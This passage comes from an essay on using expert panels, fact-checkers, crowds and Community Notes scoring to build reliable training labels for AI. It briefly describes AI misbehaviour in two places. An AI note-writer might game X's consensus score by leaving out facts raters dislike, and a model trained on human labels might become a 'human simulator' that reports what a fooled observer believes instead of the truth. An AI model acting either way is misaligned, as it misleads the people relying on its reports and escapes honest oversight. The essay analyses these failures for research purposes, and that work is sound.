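where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the distance from the boundary into a probability. Suppose *z* is 1 and σ is 0.5. A lenient expert with a boundary at 0.5 gives at least a 3 about 84% of the time, and a strict one with a boundary at 1.5 does so about 16% of the time. They will usually disagree, and neither is wrong about the election.

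To estimate the boundaries, V-Dem needs cases that different experts have all rated, so some experts score several countries or short descriptions of invented ones. The model can then adjust for a strict expert's low scores, and it gives less weight to experts whose ratings fit poorly with everyone else's.

The formula depends only on the difference between *z* and τ. If every expert raises her boundaries by 0.3 in the same year, the scores look the same as if democracy had fallen by 0.3 in every country. V-Dem's model holds each expert's boundaries constant over time, so its estimates of democracy would fall.

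### The dispute over democratic decline

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) raises the possibility that experts who rate how democratic countries are began to judge the same conduct more harshly. Average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House, two organisations that publish such ratings, both fell over the preceding decade. News coverage of democratic decline grew over the same period and may have influenced the experts who read it.

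Little and Meng therefore turned to indicators that need little judgment. They argue that incumbents would be winning more if democracy were in broad decline. But ruling parties had lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had, if anything, fallen. Formal limits on executive power had held steady or grown slightly, and leaders were evading term limits no more often than before. More journalists were in prison, but fewer were being killed.

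Little and Meng don't rule out a decline that only judgment can detect, and they accept that democracy has eroded in countries such as Hungary and Venezuela. In a later reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they write that both sides agree that some countries are becoming less democratic. The dispute is about the global average.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom work on V-Dem, replied that whether democracy has declined depends heavily on how one defines and measures it. A measure based on who wins elections can miss restrictions on courts, the press or civil liberties. They also pointed out that seemingly objective indicators have their own errors and biases. For example, a constant rate of election defeats for governments is hard to interpret, because an unpopular government might have lost more often if it had not controlled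 television.

Marquardt, Pemstein, Knutsen and colleagues tested whether pessimism about democracy worldwide affected how V-Dem's own experts judged individual countries (*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, 2025). About a fifth of the experts, 334 in all, took part, and 88% of them believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The team asked half of them about the global trend first and then about the country they knew best, and the other half in the reverse order. If pessimism about the world affected their judgments, those asked about the global trend first should have rated their own country more pessimistically.

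On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), they averaged 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team also asked about local restaurants, which should have nothing to do with democracy. Experts who had first thought about the global trend were less positive about the restaurants, 0.63 against 0.71, a statistically significant difference.

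Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their mood from affecting judgments in their speciality. But chance could explain why the effect was larger for restaurants than for democracy, and the uncertainty around the democracy result is compatible with a drop of up to 0.11. One question is also a weaker influence than ten years of headlines. Most of these experts were already pessimistic, so the experiment mainly measured how a reminder affects pessimists.

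The team also compared the experts' opinions with their earlier V-Dem ratings. On the variables closest to democracy, the ratings followed the experts' views of the local trend (a coefficient of 0.16) more closely than their views of the global one (0.09). On the eight vaguest variables, the coefficients were closer, at 0.16 and 0.12. This is decent evidence that experts draw mainly on what they know about the country. It is little help in detecting a shift that affected nearly all of them, because comparing experts with one another can only reveal influences that differ between them.

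Neither side has shown that the other's measure is wrong. It would help to have experts rate the same descriptions of invented countries every few years. The descriptions wouldn't change, so falling scores would have to come from changing standards.

### Agreement among fact-checkers

Fact-checkers judge single claims, which should be easier than judging a whole country. Researchers often use their verdicts as reference answers, including in studies of how well crowds of ordinary people judge news. Published estimates of how often fact-checkers agree with one another vary widely.

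*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Chloe Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had been examined by both. Their ratings of those statements had a kappa of 0.52, lower than social scientists usually accept when two people code the same material. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements that one of them called "half true" or "mostly false".

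Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. The two organizations gave the same rating to about 70% of them. After the researchers adjusted for minor differences between the rating scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

Much of the gap between these studies comes from how they define disagreement. If one organisation rates a claim "false" and another rates it "mostly false", that counts as disagreement in a study of exact ratings but not in a study of opposite verdicts. The choice of claims also matters. Lim studied politicians' statements, which often attach a misleading conclusion to a correct number, whereas Snopes checks many viral rumours, which are often simply false.

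The choice of which claims to check can by itself produce large differences in agreement rates. Suppose two fact-checkers agree on 98% of blatant claims and 50% of ambiguous ones. Their overall agreement is 88% if four claims in five are blatant and 60% if only one in five is, even though neither organisation works any differently. These rates also cannot be applied to claims that only one of them chose to check.

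Agreement by chance is also high when nearly every claim is false. Two fact-checkers who rely on the same government statistics, or read each other's articles, will share any mistakes in them. These problems hardly matter for blatantly false claims, because the evidence is usually plain enough for others to check. But rating a claim about the minimum wage "half true" is a judgment about emphasis as much as fact, so another competent organisation may well choose a different rating.

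### Errors in expert-written test questions

Developers test AI models on difficult questions written by specialists, who also supply the answer key. These questions aren't usually controversial, so they show how often experts get the answer wrong even when politics isn't involved.

David Rein and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how reliably experts reach the reference answer when they built GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field, who had or were working towards a doctorate, matched the answer key 65% of the time without seeing it. Skilled people from other fields matched it 34% of the time, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question.

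In the 35% of cases where an expert disagreed with the question writer, either could have been mistaken, so that figure isn't the answer key's error rate. After seeing the writer's answer and explanation, experts admitted clear mistakes in some of these cases, and counting those as agreement raises the rate from 65% to 74%. Some experts may have conceded too readily, because it is hard to judge an explanation independently after being told it is correct.

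Rein and colleagues also released GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of 198 questions chosen mainly because both experts had reached the writer's answer. This kind of filter works well if experts err independently. Suppose a tenth of the writers' answers are wrong, and each expert picks the writer's answer 72% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Then only about 0.2% of the answers that both experts match are wrong. But if the wrong answers come from an error that textbooks repeat, and 60% of experts have learned it, about 7% of the answers that pass the filter are wrong.

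*Humanity's Last Exam*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, has about 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Its organisers kept only questions that leading AI models had failed. This filter makes an exam harder, but it also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted keys are wrong, and models fail 95% of those questions but only 10% of the sound ones. A third of the questions that pass the filter then have wrong keys, and reviewers have to find them. The reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

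FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It used its own AI system to search the literature and had specialists check a sample. It estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers. For a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, the listed answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and it may not be a gas.

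The exam's organisers then commissioned reviews of their own. Experts disagreed with the key on about 15% of the public questions and about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. So the estimated error rate in these subjects depends on who checks the answers and what they count as an error. If the 18% are all real errors, the agreement ceiling on those questions is about 82%.

### Many teams with the same data

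Most panels record an expert's conclusion without the analysis behind it. Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams for their analyses. All the teams used the same international survey data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies.

The teams produced more than 1,200 statistical models. In more than half, immigration's effect on support was indistinguishable from zero. In about a quarter, immigration reduced support, and in about a sixth, it increased support. In their overall conclusions, around 60% of the teams rejected the hypothesis, about a quarter supported it, and the rest thought these data couldn't test it.

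Breznau and colleagues then recorded the choices they could identify in each team's analysis, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration. Together with the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs, these choices explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. On this evidence, a developer who consulted one competent team would have received an answer that another competent team might well contradict, and she couldn't have predicted that answer from what she knew about the team.

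George Borjas and Breznau later re-examined the same experiment in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. Before the analysis began, the participating researchers had said whether they wanted immigration laws to be looser or tighter. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find more negative ones. Other participants rated the quality of each team's methods and gave lower scores to those of teams with strong views on either side.

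Both results can be true. If two equally large groups differ by 0.4 standard deviations on average, group membership accounts for only 4% of the total variation. Researchers' politics can therefore contribute to differences in their results even if most of the variation has other causes. The later finding is also less certain than one from a randomised experiment, because the researchers' opinions weren't randomly assigned and few of the teams opposed immigration.

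Averaging all 73 teams' results would not correct for faults in the surveys, which every team used.

### What a panel can certify

A panel can certify the truth when its members could have disagreed but agreed because of the evidence. Agreement on human-caused warming meets this condition because several independent lines of evidence support it. A technical test question meets a similar condition when two or three experts reach the answer in the key without seeing it, preferably by different methods. A developer can use both kinds of answer as references and mark conflicting labels wrong, while allowing for the possibility that a test question's key is wrong.

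A panel can establish what economists thought about the minimum wage at the time they were asked, in response to the exact wording of the question. For example, economists were almost evenly split in 2013 over whether a $9 minimum wage would make jobs noticeably harder to find, so a rater who prefers an answer claiming that nearly all of them expected large losses has made a factual error.

Whether democracy has declined worldwide, or whether immigration weakens support for social policies, depends on choices that competent people make differently, so a panel can supply a range of defensible answers. The range should be narrower than everything experts have produced, since the immigration teams' peers rated some of the methods poorly. An answer within the range is acceptable if it includes its assumptions, such as defining democracy as competitive elections. An answer outside the range is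 probably wrong, and so is one that presents a single figure from within it as settled. A developer who wants labels to reward accuracy on these questions has to ask raters to judge each answer's stated confidence as well as its conclusion, because two answers may both give defensible estimates while only one mentions that there are others.

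## Inferring the truth from what raters believe

When no panel can supply a reference answer, a developer can try to infer one from the raters' beliefs. The simplest way is to average those beliefs. Other methods also ask raters how confident they are or what they expect other people to answer, or use past ratings to see which raters usually disagree with each other. Each method assumes some link between belief and truth, and that link is weakest on disputed questions.

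### Small crowds against fact-checkers

Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, as in Condorcet's theorem. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested averaging on 207 news articles from a set supplied by Facebook. Facebook's software had favoured articles that were widely shared, looked likely to be false, or concerned civic or health topics. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to half an hour. The crowd consisted of 1,128 Americans recruited online, who spent about 36 seconds per article and read only the headline and opening lines, though half also saw the publisher's web domain.

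Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of politically balanced groups. With 22 ratings per article and the publisher visible, the crowd's average correlated at 0.66 with the average of the three fact-checkers, while the fact-checkers correlated at 0.62 with one another. The researchers conclude that a small crowd can match professionals.

This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than any one fact-checker's. If fact-checkers correlate at 0.62 with one another, a fourth of the same quality would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. So 22 people glancing at a headline nearly match one professional's research, which is still impressive given that ten ratings cost about $0.90.

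The crowd did worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers. Given one true article and one that wasn't, a large enough crowd rated the true one higher 90% to 92% of the time when all three fact-checkers agreed, but only 74% to 78% of the time when they didn't. Some of that drop probably comes from the reference answers, which are less reliable when fact-checkers disagree.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got a less favourable result with fresh news. They had ordinary people and professional fact-checkers evaluate 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication, and collected 12,883 evaluations. Machine-learning models that used the crowd's ratings identified false stories better than simple averages or votes did, but neither approach did as well as the professionals.

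Timing may explain part of the difference. Allen and colleagues' crowd rated articles more than three months after the fact-checkers had started on them, so corrections and further coverage had had time to spread. The two studies also chose stories and measured success differently, so the effect of timing alone is unknown. CSMaP's *A Modest Ox* (2021), from the New York University centre that ran the fresh-news study, gives another reason for caution. Averaging became famous when a crowd at a fair guessed the weight of an ox. Judging news is different because people who write false stories are trying to fool the reader.

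The studies also differ on who should be in the crowd. Godel and colleagues got their best results from respondents who knew a lot about politics. Allen and colleagues found that choosing such people roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another, but didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26. Similarly, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of Democrats was not significantly better than a balanced one.

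Allen and colleagues expect partisan biases to cancel out in a balanced crowd, but this happens only if the biases are about equally strong and point in opposite directions. The United States has two parties of similar size. Allen and colleagues warn that where one group heavily outnumbers another, averaging could let the majority certify falsehoods about the minority.

### Crowds from one party

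In 2019, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola tested whether a crowd can become more accurate when all its members belong to the same party. They grouped Democrats with Democrats and Republicans with Republicans, and asked for numerical answers to politically charged questions of fact. People then saw the average estimate of others in their group and could revise their own. The estimates became more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together.

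This can happen if people who start close to the truth are less willing to change their guesses. Suppose the true figure is 10 and three people guess 12, 18 and 30, for an average of 20. If the first person keeps their guess and the others move halfway towards the average, the guesses become 12, 19 and 25, and the average falls to about 18.7. The group still overestimates because everyone started too high.

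According to Allen and colleagues, other research also finds that groups from a single party beat individuals on subjects such as climate change, immigration and unemployment, and that balanced groups do better still. But talking to others doesn't always help. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on both how far a few people dominate the exchange and how the first guesses are spread.

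Averaging also has more room to improve numerical estimates than choices between two answers. If 70% of a group believes a false claim, averaging their votes gives 70% support for it.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Someone who knows an answer is usually more confident than someone who is guessing, so her vote should arguably count for more. Suppose two raters are each 60% sure that a claim is true and a third is 90% sure that it is false. A majority vote would label the claim true, but the raters' probabilities that it is true (60%, 60% and 10%) average 43%, so a confidence-weighted vote would label it false.

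A minority can outweigh a large majority only if it is much more confident. If 70% of raters are each 70% sure of a false claim, the other 30% would have to be about 97% sure that it is false to bring the average probability assigned to the claim below one half.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) shows how weighting votes by confidence can fail. The researchers asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no, so the wrong answer still won after weighting. But across the 290 questions where the researchers measured confidence, their figures imply that weighting made about 15% fewer mistakes than a plain majority vote.

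People's confidence tracks their accuracy when they can tell what they know from what they are guessing. It doesn't when the same evidence misleads most people, because misleading evidence can feel as convincing as good evidence. Asher Koriat showed in 2012 that people tend to be more confident in answers that are widely shared, whether or not those answers are right. So on questions that most people get wrong, the more confident of two people is more likely to be mistaken.

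UK AISI suggests trying to weight training labels by confidence. A developer could give less weight to choices a rater was unsure about, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Identifying such raters requires test questions with known answers, and a rater's confidence may be a good guide to her accuracy on geography but not on vaccines.

### The surprisingly popular answer

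Prelec and colleagues propose asking each person to answer a yes-or-no question and to estimate what percentage of other people will say yes. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 65% say yes but people on average expect 75% to say yes, then 35% say no when people expected 25%, so the chosen answer is no.

To see why this might work, suppose that 85% of people would say yes if the true answer were yes, and 65% would say yes even if it were no. Everyone knows these two percentages but not which situation they are in. Someone who gives yes a probability *q* should therefore predict that the share of yes votes will be

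$$0.85q + 0.65(1-q)$$

The predicted share of "yes" answers always lies between 65% and 85%. If the true answer is no, the actual share is 65%, so "yes" falls short of the predictions. If people give "yes" a 50% chance on average, they predict a 75% share, as in the example. Averaging their confidence would then produce a tie, but comparing the actual share with the predictions still finds the right answer.

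The proof for the general case has two steps. Call the correct answer T. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{vote T} \mid \text{T is true})}{P(\text{vote T} \mid \text{T is false})} = \frac{\text{odds of T, given a vote for T}}{\text{odds of T before anyone votes}}$$

People who vote for T think it more likely than people who vote against it, so a vote for T raises the odds of T. The right-hand side is therefore above 1, and T gets more votes when it is true than it would if it were false. In the second step, each person predicts a weighted average of those two vote shares, so on average people underestimate the vote for T.

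The proof assumes a very large group of people who draw on separate pieces of evidence, reason correctly from them, and know how the votes would split if each answer were true. No real group meets these conditions exactly, but the rule can still work when some of them are not fully met. For instance, it works if people simply predict the vote for whichever answer they think more likely.

In the Philadelphia case, people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. People who said no knew the capital was Harrisburg but expected most people to guess wrong. The predicted share of yes votes was therefore very high, and the actual share was lower.

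The rule made 21.3% fewer mistakes than a majority vote across 490 questions, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged from photographs, and the prices of modern artworks. On state capitals, it made 48% fewer mistakes, but Prelec and colleagues had built each of those questions around the state's largest city, which invites the error that the rule corrects. On general knowledge, it made only 14% fewer, although the majority was wrong on about half of those questions. People mostly predicted splits between 40% and 60% on these questions, so they had little idea what others would say, and their predictions gave the rule little information.

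The surprisingly popular rule can also correct experts, as it did when gallery professionals judged the prices of artworks. The professionals knew that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so each leaned towards a low price. For a work worth $100,000, an individual professional recognised that it was above $30,000 about 30% of the time, while a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

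### When the predictions mislead

The rule fails if the people who know the truth don't foresee the majority's error. Suppose 70% of raters believe a false claim and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 30% know it is false. If they realise that most people believe it and predict 75%, the average prediction is 78.5%. The actual figure of 70% is lower, so the rule rejects the claim. But if they assume that other people also know the claim is false and predict 40%, the average prediction is 68% and the rule endorses the claim, even though everyone's belief about it is the same in both cases.

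The rule relies on an informed minority, so it can't help when there is none. Prelec and colleagues accept that when the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that best fits it may be false. They suggest asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence", which makes this limit explicit but doesn't remove it.

A misinformed minority can cause a worse failure. Suppose 10% of raters believe the Moon landings were faked and correctly predict that 10% will say so, while everyone else predicts 3%. The average prediction is 3.7%, which is below the actual 10%, so the rule selects "faked" as the correct answer. People with fringe beliefs often know they are outnumbered, as do people who know the capital of Pennsylvania, and the rule can't use votes and predictions to distinguish the two groups.

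This makes the rule risky on publicly contested questions. People learn what others think about climate change or vaccines from polls, news coverage and friends, rather than by working out what the public would believe if the claim were true. If news coverage exaggerates how many people hold a view, it will be less popular than predicted and the rule will reject it, whether or not it is true.

On a question like the minimum wage, economists could supply better votes and predictions than the public. But even then, the rule could at most recover the answer best supported by what economists know. Prelec and colleagues tested the rule only on questions with settled answers.

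### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec had already used the same idea in 2004 to reward honest answers. His Bayesian truth serum gives each person a score for her own answer and another for her prediction of everyone else's. If she gives answer *k*, her total is

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here *x̄* is the share of people who give an answer, *ȳ* is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it, *y* is her own prediction, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is zero if her prediction is perfect and negative otherwise.

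If everyone predicts that 75% will vote yes and 65% do, each yes vote scores ln(0.65/0.75), or −0.14, and each no vote scores ln(0.35/0.25), or 0.34. If α is 1, everyone also loses about 0.02 for the inaccurate prediction, and the scores add up to zero across the group, so people compete for a fixed total.

People can expect honest answers to pay more because a person's own opinion is evidence of how common it is. Someone who thinks the answer is yes should expect more yes votes than someone who thinks it is no. She will therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate the yes vote, and so she will expect "yes" to pay more. The same reasoning leads a no voter to expect "no" to pay more.

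This result is an equilibrium, meaning that honesty gives a person her best expected score if she believes the others are answering honestly and predicting well. A rater who thinks her colleagues are all writing what the company wants has no such guarantee. The usual proof also requires a large group whose members interpret evidence in the same way. In practice, few people could work out the best strategy from the formula, so researchers mostly tell them that honest answers score higher and rely on them to believe it. When Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec did this in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, the incentive led more of them to admit to questionable research practices.

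A developer could use the serum where no answer key exists, which would avoid paying raters for guessing what she thinks is correct. But the scores depend only on people's answers and predictions, so a rater who sincerely believes that a safe vaccine causes an illness maximises their expected score by saying so. Honest reports from a misinformed group are still false, although they show the developer that the raters are mistaken rather than insincere.

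### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, on the social network X, uses information about which raters usually disagree with each other. Volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. To select a note, it first required at least 84% of the note's ratings to be favourable. In March 2022 it began requiring support from people with different points of view, a method researchers call bridging.

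Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method. A computer predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
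- *i*ₙ is the note's score, the helpfulness left over once the other terms have explained what they can.

The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints by finding the numbers that best reproduce everyone's past ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if its score was at least 0.40.

Suppose two equally generous camps of raters have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and μ is 0.25. If 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second approve of note A, its score *i* and viewpoint *f* must satisfy 0.25 + *i* + *f* = 0.9 and 0.25 + *i* − *f* = 0.1, so its score is 0.25 and its viewpoint is 0.4. If 70% of each camp approves of note B, its score is 0.45 and its viewpoint is 0. Only B appears. If the first camp supplied 80% of the ratings, A would have 74% approval overall and B 70%, so a plain vote would have ranked A higher.

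The real calculation also penalises large numbers, and it penalises scores five times as heavily as viewpoints. If only the first camp has rated a note, and all its ratings are favourable, the note's score and viewpoint together must supply the missing 0.75. The smallest total penalty comes from a viewpoint of 0.625 and a score of 0.125, which is far below the threshold. The system therefore attributes one-sided approval mainly to partisanship until the other side also approves.

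The 2022 version then filtered the raters. It gave each note a provisional verdict, dropped people whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of those verdicts, applied further tests to people who had written notes, and ran the calculation again. This removed about half of the raters. The filter excludes careless people but, as with the Dawid–Skene method, it would also exclude a specialist who is right about questions the consensus gets wrong.

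### Accuracy and coverage of the notes

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users, showing some a potentially misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes selected by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim, compared with 22% for notes selected by supermajority. In a larger survey the following April, the reduction was 26% for bridging notes. People who saw notes while using Twitter normally were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts.

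The paper calls notes "objectively informative" if they reduce agreement with a potentially misleading post, but a persuasive false note on an accurate post would do the same. The surveys show that the notes changed people's minds, but this brought them closer to the truth only if the notes were correct.

Direct checks of accuracy are encouraging but narrow. *Community Notes* (2025) cites early research suggesting that notes rated "helpful" tend to be accurate on at least some subjects. In that research, a team led by Matthew Allen examined 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them accurate. This figure does not measure how many false posts receive a note.

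Few notes ever appear. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.33 million notes and 212.9 million ratings from a June 2026 copy of X's public data. X had published 10.85% of the notes, and the share varied widely by subject:

| Subject of the note | Share published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
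| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Low publication rates on divisive subjects don't prove that the system is suppressing accurate notes, because people may also write worse notes about immigration than about scams. Nobody checked whether the unpublished notes were true. The subject labels are also rough, since the researchers assigned them by keyword and could classify only 21% of the notes. But the pattern is what one would expect from a rule that requires both sides to approve. Wojcik and colleagues also designed the system to avoid publishing bad notes, even if that meant missing good ones.

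Andreou and Sirivianos think that a single left-right scale is too simple to describe the raters. When they placed raters on a second scale as well, predictions of new ratings improved. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. To check that it didn't just reflect particular topics, they estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine, then predicted ratings of those notes. The second scale improved these predictions more than the first did. This is good evidence of a second kind of disagreement, but it doesn't establish that the disagreement is about trust in institutions.

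Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. An accurate note about vaccines may therefore have to satisfy both people who disagree about politics and people who disagree about whether to believe health agencies. Adding the second line to the calculation wouldn't by itself get the notes that divided raters most on it published, because their scores stay low either way. Some of them may simply be less helpful.

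The voting is also slow. *Community Notes* points out that a note may appear hours or days after a post, when many of the people who will see the post have already seen it. Notes in some smaller languages take longer to get enough ratings. Greek notes have a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes only 7.76% of Greek notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, about the same as the global rate.

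### Partisan raters

Contributors don't behave like a random sample of readers. Wojcik and colleagues describe early studies which found that contributors tended to rate content from the opposing political side. In the 2026 data, 71.2% of notes leaned towards their author's side. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) raises the possibility that contributors care more about correcting opponents than about neutral accuracy.

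Bridging should limit the damage, since one side can't publish a note alone, though it may still be able to block one. In a simulation that Andreou and Sirivianos describe, Truong and colleagues found that the method hid a substantial share of helpful notes and that small coordinated groups could influence which ones appeared.

Some notes also vanish after X has displayed them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) considers whether these notes were bad or whether appearing in public attracted biased or coordinated ratings that pushed their scores back down. It favours the second explanation because earlier research found the system good at selecting notes. That is weak support, since a system can be good on average and still make mistakes on the notes that later disappear. Checking a sample of vanished notes for accuracy would be a better test.

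Raters seem to respond to the scoring rule. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) studied Twitter's 2022 switch to bridging, which the company announced publicly and explained to raters in a banner. They conclude that the change reduced polarisation. Raters may have become fairer, or they may have learned to predict which notes the other side would accept, and a system that drops raters for disagreeing with its verdicts rewards both.

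### AI-written notes and Meta's version

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and introduce notes on its own platforms. *Community Notes* describes the resulting programme as modelled on X's. In July, X began letting AI systems write notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear.

AI writers could help with coverage and speed, because they can draft a note on any post within seconds, but they can't supply the agreement among raters that most notes lack. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, X displays only about 10% of notes, and that share has been declining. More drafts would also compete for the same raters' attention. *Hyperactive Minority* cites research that favours combining AI drafts with consensus scoring over replacing human judgment altogether.

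An AI writer could also learn to optimise for the score. A person usually writes one version of a note, but a program can generate a hundred and submit the one it predicts both camps will like. That version might have better sources or a calmer tone, or it might leave out a fact that half the raters would dislike. Human raters would still make the final decision, but they would be choosing among notes already selected to please them.

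By 2026, X had also added models for particular topics and groups of users, and had limited how partisan a published note's estimated viewpoint can be. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that each of these models still represents viewpoint with a single number.

### Agreement across camps as evidence of truth

How much agreement between opposed camps tells us depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all notes are accurate and that most people in each camp judge 80% of notes correctly. The table shows what happens if X publishes a note only when both camps approve:

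| Mistakes of the two camps | Accurate notes published | Inaccurate notes published | Accuracy of published notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same note | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| Always on the same notes | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Bridging is therefore most useful against partisan errors, which one camp makes and the other notices. But even in the best case, 40% of accurate notes don't appear because one camp wrongly rejects them.

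The evidence suggests that the system selects partly for truth and partly for claims that offend neither side. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that notes linking to an outside source had 2.33 times the odds of being rated "helpful", and that notes citing highly biased sources did worse whichever side the source was on. But raters can still reject a correct conclusion they dislike. *Community Notes* warns that bridging may neglect claims that are verifiably true or false but contentious.

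A published note is thus decent evidence that its claim is true, but the absence of a note is very poor evidence either way. Readers may still take a missing note as a sign of accuracy. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings look more accurate.

A developer could apply the same equation to preference labels if each rater judged enough answers to reveal their viewpoint. It would lower the scores of answers that win only because one camp dominates the rater pool. But "human activity is warming the climate" might score lower than "many factors affect the climate", which is also true and hardly anyone would reject. To avoid rewarding the vaguer answer, the developer would have to treat a low score on a disputed claim as a reason to check the evidence, not as a mark against the answer.

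## What models trained on the labels have learned

Bridging and similar methods try to correct raters' judgments before anyone relies on them. The effect of errors that reach training depends largely on whether the model can predict them. It can learn to predict a mistake that most raters make about the same subject, but not a slip of the mouse.

### Learning the fact or the judgment

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some plans would trick the camera into showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. The system must take the trick into account to predict the video correctly.

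The researchers would therefore like to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- The "direct translator" takes what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

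Suppose a model is trained to report whether a diamond is still in a vault, using labels from people who watch the vault through a camera. It could learn to be a translator, which reports what the model knows, or a simulator, which reports what a person watching would believe. If a thief tricks the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If people label only simple cases and get them all right, both fit the labels equally well. If people make a mistake, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake.

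Similarly, a reward model could score an answer about the climate by whether it is true or by whether raters would accept it. The model that copied a misinformed majority was in effect a human simulator, and so it matched raters' labels better than an accurate model did.

The argument applies most strongly to predictable mistakes, because neither reporter could copy a random slip. It shows only that training could produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for cases in which a training method might fail and don't estimate how often it would.

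*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used a weak AI model in place of the human rater. The researchers trained a stronger model on the weak one's labels and measured how far it improved on the weak one. In one case, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time labelled pictures for a newer one. The newer one was right 64.2% of the time after training on those labels and 74.9% after training on true labels, so the old classifier's labels closed 41.5% of the gap between 56.6% and 74.9%.

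On language tasks, the stronger model closed about 20% of the gap with ordinary training and about 80% with a method that discouraged it from copying its supervisor's errors. When every question included a sentence revealing the supervisor's answer, which made copying trivial, the stronger model closed only 0.2% of the gap with ordinary training and 4.6% with the other method.

This is an extreme case, since raters don't write their verdicts into the question. In the unmodified tasks, the strongest models copied their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller models did. But the researchers warn that very capable models may be much better at imitating people than the models tested were at imitating a weak model. Language models learn from text in which people state their beliefs, so a popular false belief should be among the easiest errors for them to predict.

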